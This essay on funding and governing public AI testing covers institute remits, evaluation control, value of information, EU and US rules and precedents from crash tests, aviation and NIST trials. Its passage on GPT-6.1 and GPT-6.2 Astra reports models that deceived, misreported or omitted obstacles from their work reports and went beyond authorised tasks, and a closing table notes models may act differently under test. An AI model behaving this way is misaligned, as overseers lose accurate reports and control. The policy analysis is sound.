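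Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* described a 2025 remit that included testing foreign AI systems and capabilities that might threaten national security. It also cited a Wired report that managers had earlier told staff to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in models. Someone trained to measure unequal treatment of job applicants could use some of the same statistics to measure political slant, but the new work would not benefit job applicants.

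A change of remit may also leave specialists with less to do. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV reported that the named participants included the Commerce Department but not the testing centre. Some officials had already complained to the Wall Street Journal that the executive order gave work the centre was doing to a new group. If two teams do the same job, the government pays twice for scarce expertise, even within security testing.

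### Who controls a shared test

In a November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues examined whether taking part in an evaluation gives people authority over it. They distinguish authority over a test's design (what to test and how to score it) from authority over its infrastructure (computing power, data, money and model access). Three researchers coded public documents on 12 African projects from November 2022 to December 2025, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

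African teams were at most partly independent in the projects where Africans led the design but outsiders supplied the infrastructure. Only two teams, which controlled both the design and the infrastructure, reached the study's highest level of independence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, tested speech recognition, and the South African team behind SAfriSenti tested how well software detects the feelings expressed in a text.

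Controlling an evaluation did not always require large sums. Sunbird used about 20 hours of AI processor time for one study, paid for by a foundation grant. In another project, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal scans for a study led from Barcelona. The analysis ran on a single consumer-grade processor, but no African institution designed the evaluation or carried out the analysis. The hospitals lacked the expertise and authority to run it, which better hardware alone would not have provided.

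The researchers also studied three joint exercises that the international network of testing institutes held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya, the network's only African member, began by labelling and analysing answers in Kiswahili. In the third exercise, which tested agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan researchers, who were best able to notice the errors in Kiswahili, had little control over the scoring.

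National wealth does not fully explain this division. Like Kenya, Canada has no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises, while Australia ran its own tests in two. The documents do not show that Kenya or Canada wanted to run models and could not, since each may have agreed to specialise. The study defines independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, so the link between independence and infrastructure is partly true by definition. Because the study covers only 12 projects, Adan and colleagues call the result a documented pattern rather than a statistical one.

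The pattern still matters for a shared programme because an institute that alone controls the platform can decide whether anyone repeats its partners' tasks on the next model. Kenya's tasks, for example, concerned crimes that ordinary people already face, and the exercise included them because Kenyan staff could propose them. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant receive direct access to models, lead at least one part of the exercise and keep the right to publish and reuse its tools. They also recommend funding permanent teams, because all 12 African projects relied on temporary resources.

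### Departures, dependence and redirection

Some staff will leave for the companies they tested. A tester who hopes for a job at a developer may test its models less strictly, and one who moves there will know the secret test tasks. Governments can reduce both risks with waiting periods before staff can join a developer, rules against testing a company while discussing a job with it, and regular replacement of tasks. Waiting periods make government jobs less attractive, so they work best when limited to staff who have seen the most sensitive material.

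Many of the best-qualified people have worked at a developer, so a ban on anyone with such ties would exclude them. AISI's leadership shows that people also move from companies into government. According to the Federation of American Scientists, many leading industry researchers seek university posts at much lower salaries for more freedom in their research. A government laboratory could attract such people by letting them publish, so the halt to the American centre's reports probably makes recruitment harder.

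Voluntary access creates a different pressure on testers. Adan and colleagues cite the argument that researchers who depend on industry resources may avoid unwelcome findings even when nobody censors them. Suppose a tester values next year's access five times as much as publishing a finding. If publishing brings more than a 20% chance of losing that access, the tester is better off staying silent, though the public may be worse off.

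Developers have kept working with AISI after it found and reported weaknesses in their models, which is some reassurance. OpenAI's call for the American centre to have more resources and responsibilities is weaker evidence, since a developer may prefer a familiar civilian tester to a security agency. A law could require access, but a reluctant company might then supply the model and withhold the engineers who can explain it. Governments could set a minimum level of access by law and use voluntary agreements for deeper work.

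Large developers are also hiring outside evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press report what role this leaves for government testing. One answer is that public staff can check the evaluators' work and run tests that need secret information, but only if their access doesn't depend on the developer approving each test.

A small team is also easy to redirect, as the American centre's recent history suggests. Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, but a team that gains influence through one president's interest can lose it when that interest fades. A law that required work on both everyday and catastrophic risks would offer more protection, especially if it reserved staff for each. Governments can also spread specialists across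 several institutions. For instance, NIST's other measurement staff can continue testing models on unseen data while the centre concentrates on security. This duplicates some management, but an official who wanted to end either kind of testing would have to reorganise more than one team.

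## What follows from a test result

A well-staffed institute with full access to a model can still produce results that change nobody's decision. Decision theorists measure the usefulness of a result by its value of information. This is the expected value of the best action someone can choose after seeing the result, minus the expected value of the best action they could choose without it. If *a* stands for an action and *r* for a result,

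value of information = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *P*(*r*) × max<sub>*a*</sub> *E*[value of *a* | *r*] − max<sub>*a*</sub> *E*[value of *a*]

The first term averages the value of the best action for each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. If the same action is best whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the test has no decision value, however accurate it is.

### A worked example

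Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being hazardous. Releasing a hazardous model causes society a loss of 100, and holding back any model causes a loss of 15 (these figures are invented). Without a test, releasing the model is better than holding it back, because the expected loss is 10 rather than 15.

The developer then starts using a test that flags 80% of hazardous models and 10% of safe ones. The developer holds back every flagged model and releases the rest.

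| Model and result | Probability | Action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, flagged | 8% | Hold back | 1.20 |
| Safe, flagged | 9% | Hold back | 1.35 |
| Hazardous, not flagged | 2% | Release | 2.00 |
| Safe, not flagged | 81% | Release | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 4.55 |

The test reduces the expected loss from 10 to 4.55, so it is worth up to 5.45. If the developer acts on only 30% of flagged results and releases the other flagged models anyway, the gain falls to 30% of 5.45, or about 1.6.

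The gain also depends on what people believed before the test. Someone who thought the chance of a hazard was below about 2% would release even a flagged model, and someone who thought it was above about 44% would hold back even a model that passed, so the test has no decision value for either of them. This is a problem for the dual-purpose argument, because people who are very confident in one outlook may agree that a hazard test is accurate and still have no use for it.

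These figures count losses to everyone, but the developer decides whether to release the model. A flagged model has a 47% chance of being hazardous (8/17), so releasing it has an expected loss of 47. If the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, its expected loss is 4.7, which is less than the 15 it would lose by holding the model back, so it will release the model. It would need to bear about 32% of the harm before holding the model back became the smaller loss. Laws, contracts and public pressure can raise the developer's share.

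### Developers' own rules

A developer can act on a test result faster than anyone else, and some do. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said safety and alignment involve "a trade-off".

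The delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It also reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

GPT-6.2 has a related fault. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety document, which says the new models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI may have had good reasons to release GPT-6.2 and not GPT-6.1, but outsiders cannot check those reasons without comparable scores for both models and the level at which OpenAI would have stopped a release.

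The faults that stopped GPT-6.1 would also have bothered customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix them. The case is weaker evidence that a developer would hold back a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

A test result that reveals a hazard can make a product worse for honest customers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model but tightened its default limits on high-risk requests. It acknowledged that the limits restrict some legitimate research and make the model less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security work.

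Partial restrictions like these also affect how much a test is worth. Suppose restricting a model costs 4 and reduces the harm from a hazardous model from 100 to 20. Restricting every model without testing would have an expected loss of 6. Restricting only flagged models would reduce this to 4.28, so the test would be worth only 1.72. A government should therefore pay less for the test when cheap precautions are more effective.

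A developer can also change its own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the version that took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In the example, if there is a 70% chance that a rival will soon release a model that causes the same harm, holding back a flagged model avoids an expected loss of only about 14, which is less than the 15 lost by doing so. If every developer reasons this way, they all release. A rule that binds all of them would remove this reason to release.

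### The European Commission's powers

The EU has such a rule. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) says the office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release and restrict access to it. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

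So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests sent in late August. One asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August.)

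According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents in November. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter mentions no evaluation, withdrawal or fine under the new powers.

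The Commission may be moving slowly because it cannot yet do much testing itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, and to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

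Delay reduces the value of a test. If the harm from a model and the cost of withdrawing it both build up evenly over a year on sale, a regulator that takes six months to act on a result loses half the gain. The test in the example is then worth about 2.7 instead of 5.45. Testing the model before release would avoid this loss if the regulator had the staff and equipment to finish in time.

Fines may also be too small to change a release decision. A developer with a turnover of €20bn could face a fine of up to €600m. If it put the chance of that fine at 10%, the expected cost would be €60m, which could easily be less than the revenue from releasing a leading model two months earlier. The power to remove a model from the market is a stronger deterrent because the developer would lose the revenue it hoped to gain.

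For now, these powers are mainly useful for assessing catastrophic risk. Developers of the most advanced models must address chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks and loss of control, though their duties also cover manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. National authorities supervise most everyday products, and the main duties for recruitment software and other high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. A tester who finds bias in a recruitment tool before then will have to rely more on other laws or on the buyer.

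### The White House accord

The United States has chosen a voluntary approach. The one-page accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in September 2026 has four layers of control. As quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, it commits each company to:

- monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended access to other systems;
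- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The external auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether a model is safe to release. If a company's monitoring worked as designed and correctly identified a model as dangerous, the company would still receive a good audit. The board committee would then have to oversee a remedy, but the accord does not oblige the company to hold the model back.

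National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it and does not name the auditors. It also does not define independence. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter requirements. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that a company could hire as its auditor the firm that helped design its controls, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Two companies could then keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

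The accord still makes it somewhat more likely that someone will act on a bad result. A director will find a written warning harder to ignore, and the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that broke its public promise. The Cato Institute considers the freedom to choose an auditor an advantage, because it avoids a government licensing scheme that could slow innovation. It sees a drawback in the accord not specifying when the government may step in, which leaves companies unsure what a bad result could lead to.

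The accord names only severe dangers, so it offers little to a hospital that wants to know whether a model summarises consultations correctly. More may follow, because Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

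### Procurement, insurance and liability

Test results affect everyday products most directly through purchasing. Suppose a hospital expects one transcription tool to save it £80,000 a year. A second tool has an even chance of saving £140,000 or nothing, depending on whether it can accurately transcribe the accents of local patients. Without a test, the hospital should buy the first tool, because the second has an expected saving of only £70,000. With an accurate test, it could buy the second tool if it works and the first if it doesn't, for an expected saving of £110,000, so the test is worth £30,000 a year to this one hospital. The test is worth nothing if the hospital has already signed a long contract for the first tool, so buyers need results before they commit.

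A public buyer can also make contract terms depend on test results, for instance by requiring the supplier to repeat the tests after every update and to return part of the fee if the error rate rises.

A government could also refuse to buy anything from a developer that ignored a hazard result. But in the release example, the threat of losing a contract worth 5 would not persuade a developer to accept a cost of 15. This would probably work only if many large customers did the same.

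Insurance can reward good results without a buyer having to understand them. If an agent has a 2% chance each year of making a £100,000 mistake for a customer, the expected claim is £2,000 a year. If tests show the chance is 0.5%, the expected claim falls to £500. Across 40 customers, that cuts expected claims by £60,000 a year, which could pay for a lot of testing. Insurers would need fresh results because agents change often. Avani Desai describes a new American scheme that combines a standard audit of a company's controls with certification of its AI agents, and includes new tests every quarter.

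Insurers can cover such mistakes because each one usually affects only a few customers. But a fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of customers on the same day, and insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. They would probably exclude the worst cases or limit what they pay, which would leave much of the catastrophic risk with the public.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, including harm to people who never bought the product. The Cato Institute suggests that audits under the accord could help courts tell recklessness or negligence from a genuine accident. A report that identified a fault before release would be strong evidence that the developer knew about it. This also gives lawyers a reason to advise against commissioning the report. A law could counter this by treating a failure to test as negligent in itself.

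A developer also can't pay more than it owns. If its assets would cover only 25 of the 100 in harm from a hazardous model, its expected liability for releasing a flagged model is about 12 (47% of 25). It still does better by releasing the model than by accepting the cost of 15, even if a court would certainly hold it responsible. Liability therefore works better for errors in bills and medical notes than for disasters that would bankrupt the developer.

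### The dispute over tests without obligations

Some critics think that testing without obligations can be worse than no testing. They worry that people become careless after a pass and that little changes after a fail. In the release example, suppose that customers drop other precautions when a model passes, so a hazardous model that passes does more harm than it would have done untested. If developers act on every flagged result, that harm would have to rise from 100 to more than 370 before the test did more damage than good. If they act on only 30% of flagged results, a rise to about 180 would be enough.

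Critics also worry that voluntary testing delays binding rules. The accord says that "over time" it may make sense to turn its steps into law, but sets no date. The Cato Institute, which supports the accord, sees it as a way to calm some of the concerns behind calls for more regulation, so it regards the effect critics fear as a benefit. It is unknown whether the accord has delayed any law, but California and Illinois passed laws on AI audits in the same year.

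The pollution audits in Gujarat support the critics up to a point, because the regulator there could cut off a plant's water or electricity. But the experiment had no group with accurate audits and a powerless regulator, so it cannot show how much the threat of a cutoff contributed.

People who want testing to come before rules reply that nobody can write a good rule without knowing how to measure what it requires. The EU's experience partly supports them, since the Commission received its powers before it had finished its own test environments. A rule that names a particular benchmark could also be out of date within a year or two. National Law Review says that technical safeguards, too, can become obsolete soon after a law prescribes them.

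However, this is as much a reason for flexible obligations as for no obligations. A law can require a developer to commission an independent test and respond to the findings, and let a regulator choose the test and update that choice.

Supporters can also argue that published results change behaviour without a government order. Developers expect scores to influence buyers. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra claiming that it had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost. But that is evidence of competition over capability, and companies may not compete as hard over how rarely their agents misreport what they did.

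Restaurant hygiene grades are a well-studied case of disclosure. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998, though some cities in the county let restaurants decide whether to display them. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

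Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found no support for the health benefit. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, and hospital admissions later fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The higher inspection scores may still reflect cleaner kitchens, or inspectors may have marked more generously once a grade was at stake. Inspections were compulsory throughout, so the case does not show the effect of disclosure alone.

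Even if the restaurant grades had worked perfectly, a similar system would suit everyday reliability better than catastrophic risk. A diner who sees a bad grade can eat elsewhere. Someone who reads that an AI model is good at finding ways into hospital networks can't protect himself by cancelling his subscription, because an attacker can still use the model. Publishing results may therefore be enough for many ordinary products, but severe hazards require someone with the power and duty to act.

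Before a government pays for better hazard tests, it should also consider how likely anyone is to act on the results. In the release example, when developers act on 30% of flagged results, improving the test so that it catches 95% of hazardous models raises its value from about 1.6 to 2.0. Keeping the original test but getting developers to act on 60% of flagged results raises the value to about 3.3. A modest way to encourage this would be to require developers to publish, within a month of a serious finding, what they changed or why they changed nothing. Legislators could then use the record of which results developers ignored to decide where a stricter rule was necessary.

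## Crash tests, product certification and aircraft testing as precedents

Insurers and governments have paid to test dangerous products for more than a century. Advocates of public funding for AI testing can cite this record, though the programmes differ in who pays and what happens after a bad result.

| Precedent | Who pays | What testers measure | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
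| Crash ratings | Governments, insurers and motoring groups | Forces on dummies in a staged crash | A low published rating, but the car stays on sale |
| Electrical product certification | Insurers at first, now mostly manufacturers | Risk of fire and electric shock | No safety mark, which often means no sale |
| Aircraft certification | Manufacturers, with public regulators and laboratories | Compliance with design rules and estimated failure rates | The aircraft cannot carry passengers |
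| NIST's technology trials | The US government | Accuracy on a shared set of data | A low score |

### Crash ratings and road deaths

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), launched its New Car Assessment Program in 1978 under Joan Claybrook. *Testimony of Joan Claybrook on suggestions for enhancements* (Claybrook, 2007) describes how engineers crashed each car into a barrier at 35 mph, while the legal safety standard used 30 mph. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the faster crash involved 36% more energy. Belted dummies recorded the forces on the head, chest and thighs.

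Nobody knew at first whether these readings predicted deaths. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, checked them against 396 fatal head-on collisions between cars that matched models NHTSA had tested. Because the two drivers being compared were in the same crash, it hardly mattered which had been more careful. All the drivers wore seat belts, and Kahane adjusted for their age and sex and for the cars' weight.

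In 125 of the collisions, a car whose dummy had recorded more than 56 g in the chest hit a car that had recorded 56 g or less (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). From weight, age and sex alone, Kahane expected 68.2 deaths in the worse-scoring cars and 77.6 in the better-scoring ones. The actual numbers were 80 and 74. The reduction in risk for drivers of the better-scoring cars was therefore

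1 − (74/80) / (77.6/68.2) = 19%

Kahane chose 56 g as the dividing line because it gave the largest difference for a sample of about this size, so 19% is probably a little high. But other dividing lines and the readings for the head and thighs gave differences in the same direction. With all three readings combined, drivers of cars with good scores had a 20–25% lower risk of death.

Test scores improved between the 1979 and 1991 models, and drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 20–25%. Kahane does not say how much of that fall the programme caused.

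American motor insurers fund a separate tester, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found that drivers of vehicles rated better in one of the IIHS frontal tests tended to have a lower risk of death, though not in every group of vehicles. Work Truck's *Vehicles With Good Side-Impact Safety Ratings Reduce Driver Risk* (2011) reported a much larger difference for the IIHS side-impact test, with drivers of vehicles rated good 70% less likely to die in left-side crashes than drivers of vehicles rated poor.

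In 2012 the institute added a "small overlap" test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that a good rating means a 12% lower risk of death in a frontal crash than a poor one. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* puts the reduction at 11% for vehicles rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, though the 5% figure is not statistically significant. These effects may look small partly because the study covers all frontal crashes, most of which do not resemble the test.

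### Designing cars for the test

Crash tests can become saturated like AI benchmarks. The institute added the small overlap test because nearly every vehicle had earned a good rating in its older frontal test, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. *Vehicle Safety*, a review by Congress's audit office, found that NHTSA's ratings had also risen until they barely differed, which left carmakers with little incentive to improve.

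Carmakers responded to the small overlap test by redesigning their vehicles, but some strengthened mainly the driver side, which the institute tested. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating, and the institute began rating passenger protection the following year.

In NHTSA's frontal crash test, driver head injury readings for small and midsize cars fell by about 40% between the 1980 and 1990 models, but dummy readings have changed little in the past 20 years. In real frontal crashes, 1.66% of belted drivers were seriously injured or killed in cars from before 1990, compared with 1.39% in 2010–21 models, a difference well within the margin of error. Critics of the test conclude that carmakers keep tuning belts and airbags for one severe type of crash that accounts for less than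 9% of severe injuries.

Kahane and the insurers' researchers compared vehicles with good and poor scores, so their results suggest that ratings can identify safer designs. These results are weaker evidence that the ratings made the whole fleet safer.

Europe's programme, Euro NCAP, published its first ratings in 1997 with support from governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. The Rover 100, whose basic design was already 17 years old, got one star, and Rover stopped making it soon afterwards, although no law required this. Buyers could act on the rating because they could choose another small car, and they had reason to because a safer car would protect them.

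### How a private safety mark became a condition of sale

William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893 and the next year opened the small laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Insurers funded it, and they had good reason to want honest tests because they paid the claims for fire damage.

UL's mark was voluntary, but it became hard to sell many products without such a mark. Cities and states adopted electrical codes under which inspectors look for certified equipment, and large retailers asked their suppliers for a mark. Federal workplace rules now require many kinds of electrical equipment to be certified by one of several recognised laboratories, including UL.

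Manufacturers now pay most of the fees, which creates the same conflict of interest that auditors face elsewhere. Testing against written standards limits this conflict, because a manufacturer gains less by looking for a lenient laboratory. Inspectors also visit factories unannounced to check that products on the line match the sample that passed. A buyer of AI would need a similar check that the model it uses is the version the evaluator tested.

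The effect of UL's testing on fires is hard to measure because building materials, wiring and circuit breakers improved over the same period. UL's history is therefore better evidence of how a voluntary test can become compulsory than of how many lives a test can save.

Product certification also covered only one of the two purposes, safety. A mark on a toaster means that the design passed tests for fire and electric shock. Consumer magazines and retailers mostly ran separate tests of how well toasters worked, even though both kinds of testing needed the same product.

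### Aircraft: one system for nuisances and disasters

Aviation is the closest precedent for a programme that both improves everyday reliability and reduces catastrophic risk. The US government founded the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics in 1915 and paid for wind tunnels that few manufacturers could have afforded. In 1928 the committee's engineers designed an engine cover that raised the top speed of one Lockheed aircraft from 157 to 177 mph. In 1933 they published measurements of 78 wing shapes, which any designer could use. They also used wind tunnels to study spins and ice on wings, both of which killed pilots.

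Certification also combines the two purposes. Engineers list the ways each system can fail, judge how bad the result would be and set a maximum rate for each level of severity. European guidance uses these approximate limits:

| Severity | Typical result | Maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Discomfort or possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
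| Hazardous | Serious injury or death for a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from accident records. Regulators started from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

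Flight trials alone cannot confirm such a low rate. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to complete the three billion failure-free hours needed.

Engineers therefore calculate the rate from failures common enough to measure. Suppose a sensor gives false readings once in 100,000 hours, and a system fails only if two of these sensors go wrong in the same hour. If the sensors fail independently, the system's failure rate is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion hours. Under certification rules, there must also be no single failure that could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it seems. Software has no wear rate to measure, so regulators instead require stricter development and checking where a fault would do more harm.

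The overall safety record of airliners is very good. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team of American and foreign aviation specialists, gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Better training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to this record, but the team says certification played a major role.

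### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had MCAS, software that pushed the nose down in certain conditions to offset the effect of larger engines on handling. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017. In its later review, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor as safety issue number one.

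*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that neither Boeing nor the FAA had classified MCAS as critical to safety. Boeing expected pilots to correct any fault, and federal guidance assumes that they respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic".

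The assumption about pilots mattered a great deal because, if a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours (the invented rate used above), the combined rate stays below one in a billion only if pilots fail to recover in fewer than one case in 10,000. The committee describes three flights on which a false reading activated MCAS. Two of the aircraft crashed. On the other flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use.

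The FAA delegates some certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who are supposed to represent the regulator's interests. The committee documented four cases in which they failed to do so. In one, in 2013, an employee agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting's minutes, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Four of these employees also knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

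In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's staff had a political interest in criticising the regulator, but the international team also found signs of undue pressure, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

One lesson is that a regulator needs enough of its own experts to know what to ask. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes the international team's finding that the FAA had "an inadequate number" of specialists on the aircraft, and that they knew too little about MCAS. The team did not say whether delegation was desirable in general, and the FAA also delegated work throughout the years of very few crashes. But if developers run most AI tests, public testers will need similar expertise.

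Severity ratings are also easy to get wrong when a higher rating costs money. Using one scale for nuisances and disasters saves work, but if a system is misclassified, a potential disaster can receive only the checks meant for a nuisance. An AI developer could make the same mistake by classing an agent's unauthorised network access as an ordinary software bug.

The FAA grounded the aircraft within three days of the second crash, after China, the EU and Canada had already done so. The aircraft was still grounded 18 months later. No American official has a comparable standing power over an AI model.

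### What NIST's search-engine trials returned

The best estimate of the financial return on public testing comes from search technology. NIST's *Shared data and community evaluations* describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked NIST in 1991 to build a collection of around a million documents, more than a single research team could afford to collect and label. NIST turned the project into a yearly trial, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992.

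NIST supplies documents and questions, and each team returns the documents its system identifies as relevant. People then judge which documents are relevant, using the teams' results to help choose which ones to check. The first trial used about 750,000 documents, roughly 60 times as many as the largest collection commonly used before it.

*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (2010), which NIST commissioned, compared the programme's costs with a scenario in which it had never existed. Rowe, Wood and colleagues asked researchers how much the programme's resources were worth to them, a method called contingent valuation. Of the 404 people who replied, 93 worked in the United States, and the estimate covers only American organisations.

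From 1991 to 2009 NIST and its partners spent about $29m, or $1.5m a year, and users spent about $1m to adopt the resources. The organisations that replied reported benefits of $105m, or $153m when extrapolated to others. After discounting at 7% a year, Rowe and colleagues calculated benefit-cost ratios of 3.35 and 5.07 respectively.

These ratios are based on respondents' own estimates of what they gained. Of the 93 American respondents, 77 had attended the workshops, so people who valued the programme were probably more likely to reply. But even if respondents overstated their benefits threefold, the programme would still have paid for itself on the lower ratio.

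The ratios also leave out the benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. Rowe and colleagues calculate from this that Americans saved up to 3.15 billion hours. That figure is much less reliable than the main estimate because the respondents were researchers guessing how their own field had affected everyone else.

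Other evidence suggests that the trials helped. One group of researchers ran successive versions of their search system on the original 1992 collection, which kept the difficulty constant, and found average improvements of 20–25% a year. NIST says most commercial search engines now use techniques that first appeared at TREC. But Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC's influence on web search had weakened since the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with the size of the web.

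NIST has also run public face-recognition tests since 2000. Developers submit software, which NIST runs on photographs they cannot see. In 2018 NIST reported that the best software failed in 0.2% of searches of a large database, down from 4% in 2014. New neural networks probably caused most of the improvement, but the shared test let buyers see it.

In 2019 NIST compared the error rates of face recognition systems across groups of people. Many systems were 10 to 100 times more likely to wrongly match photographs of two different people if those people were Asian or African American than if they were white. A single accuracy score would have hidden this difference. NIST could not take the faulty systems off the market, so the finding helped only where buyers, developers or lawmakers acted on it.

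Both programmes tested software on shared data, as many AI evaluations do, so they are good precedents for everyday reliability. But neither gives an estimate of the return on preventing a catastrophe.

### When the analogy holds for AI

Several advantages helped people test cars and aircraft well. AI shares more of these advantages when people test it for ordinary use than when they test it for severe hazards.

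| Condition | AI in everyday use | AI and catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| People can count real failures | Usually, if someone collects reports | Only near misses and smaller incidents |
| The test resembles the harm | Often | Less often, because testers need safe substitutes |
| Engineers understand how failures happen | Partly | Much less |
| The product stays the same after testing | Only if the supplier fixes the version | Only if nobody retrains it or adds tools |
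| The product behaves the same under test | Usually, if the test looks like real work | Not a safe assumption |
| Someone can act on a bad result | Buyers can choose another product | A developer or authority has to act |

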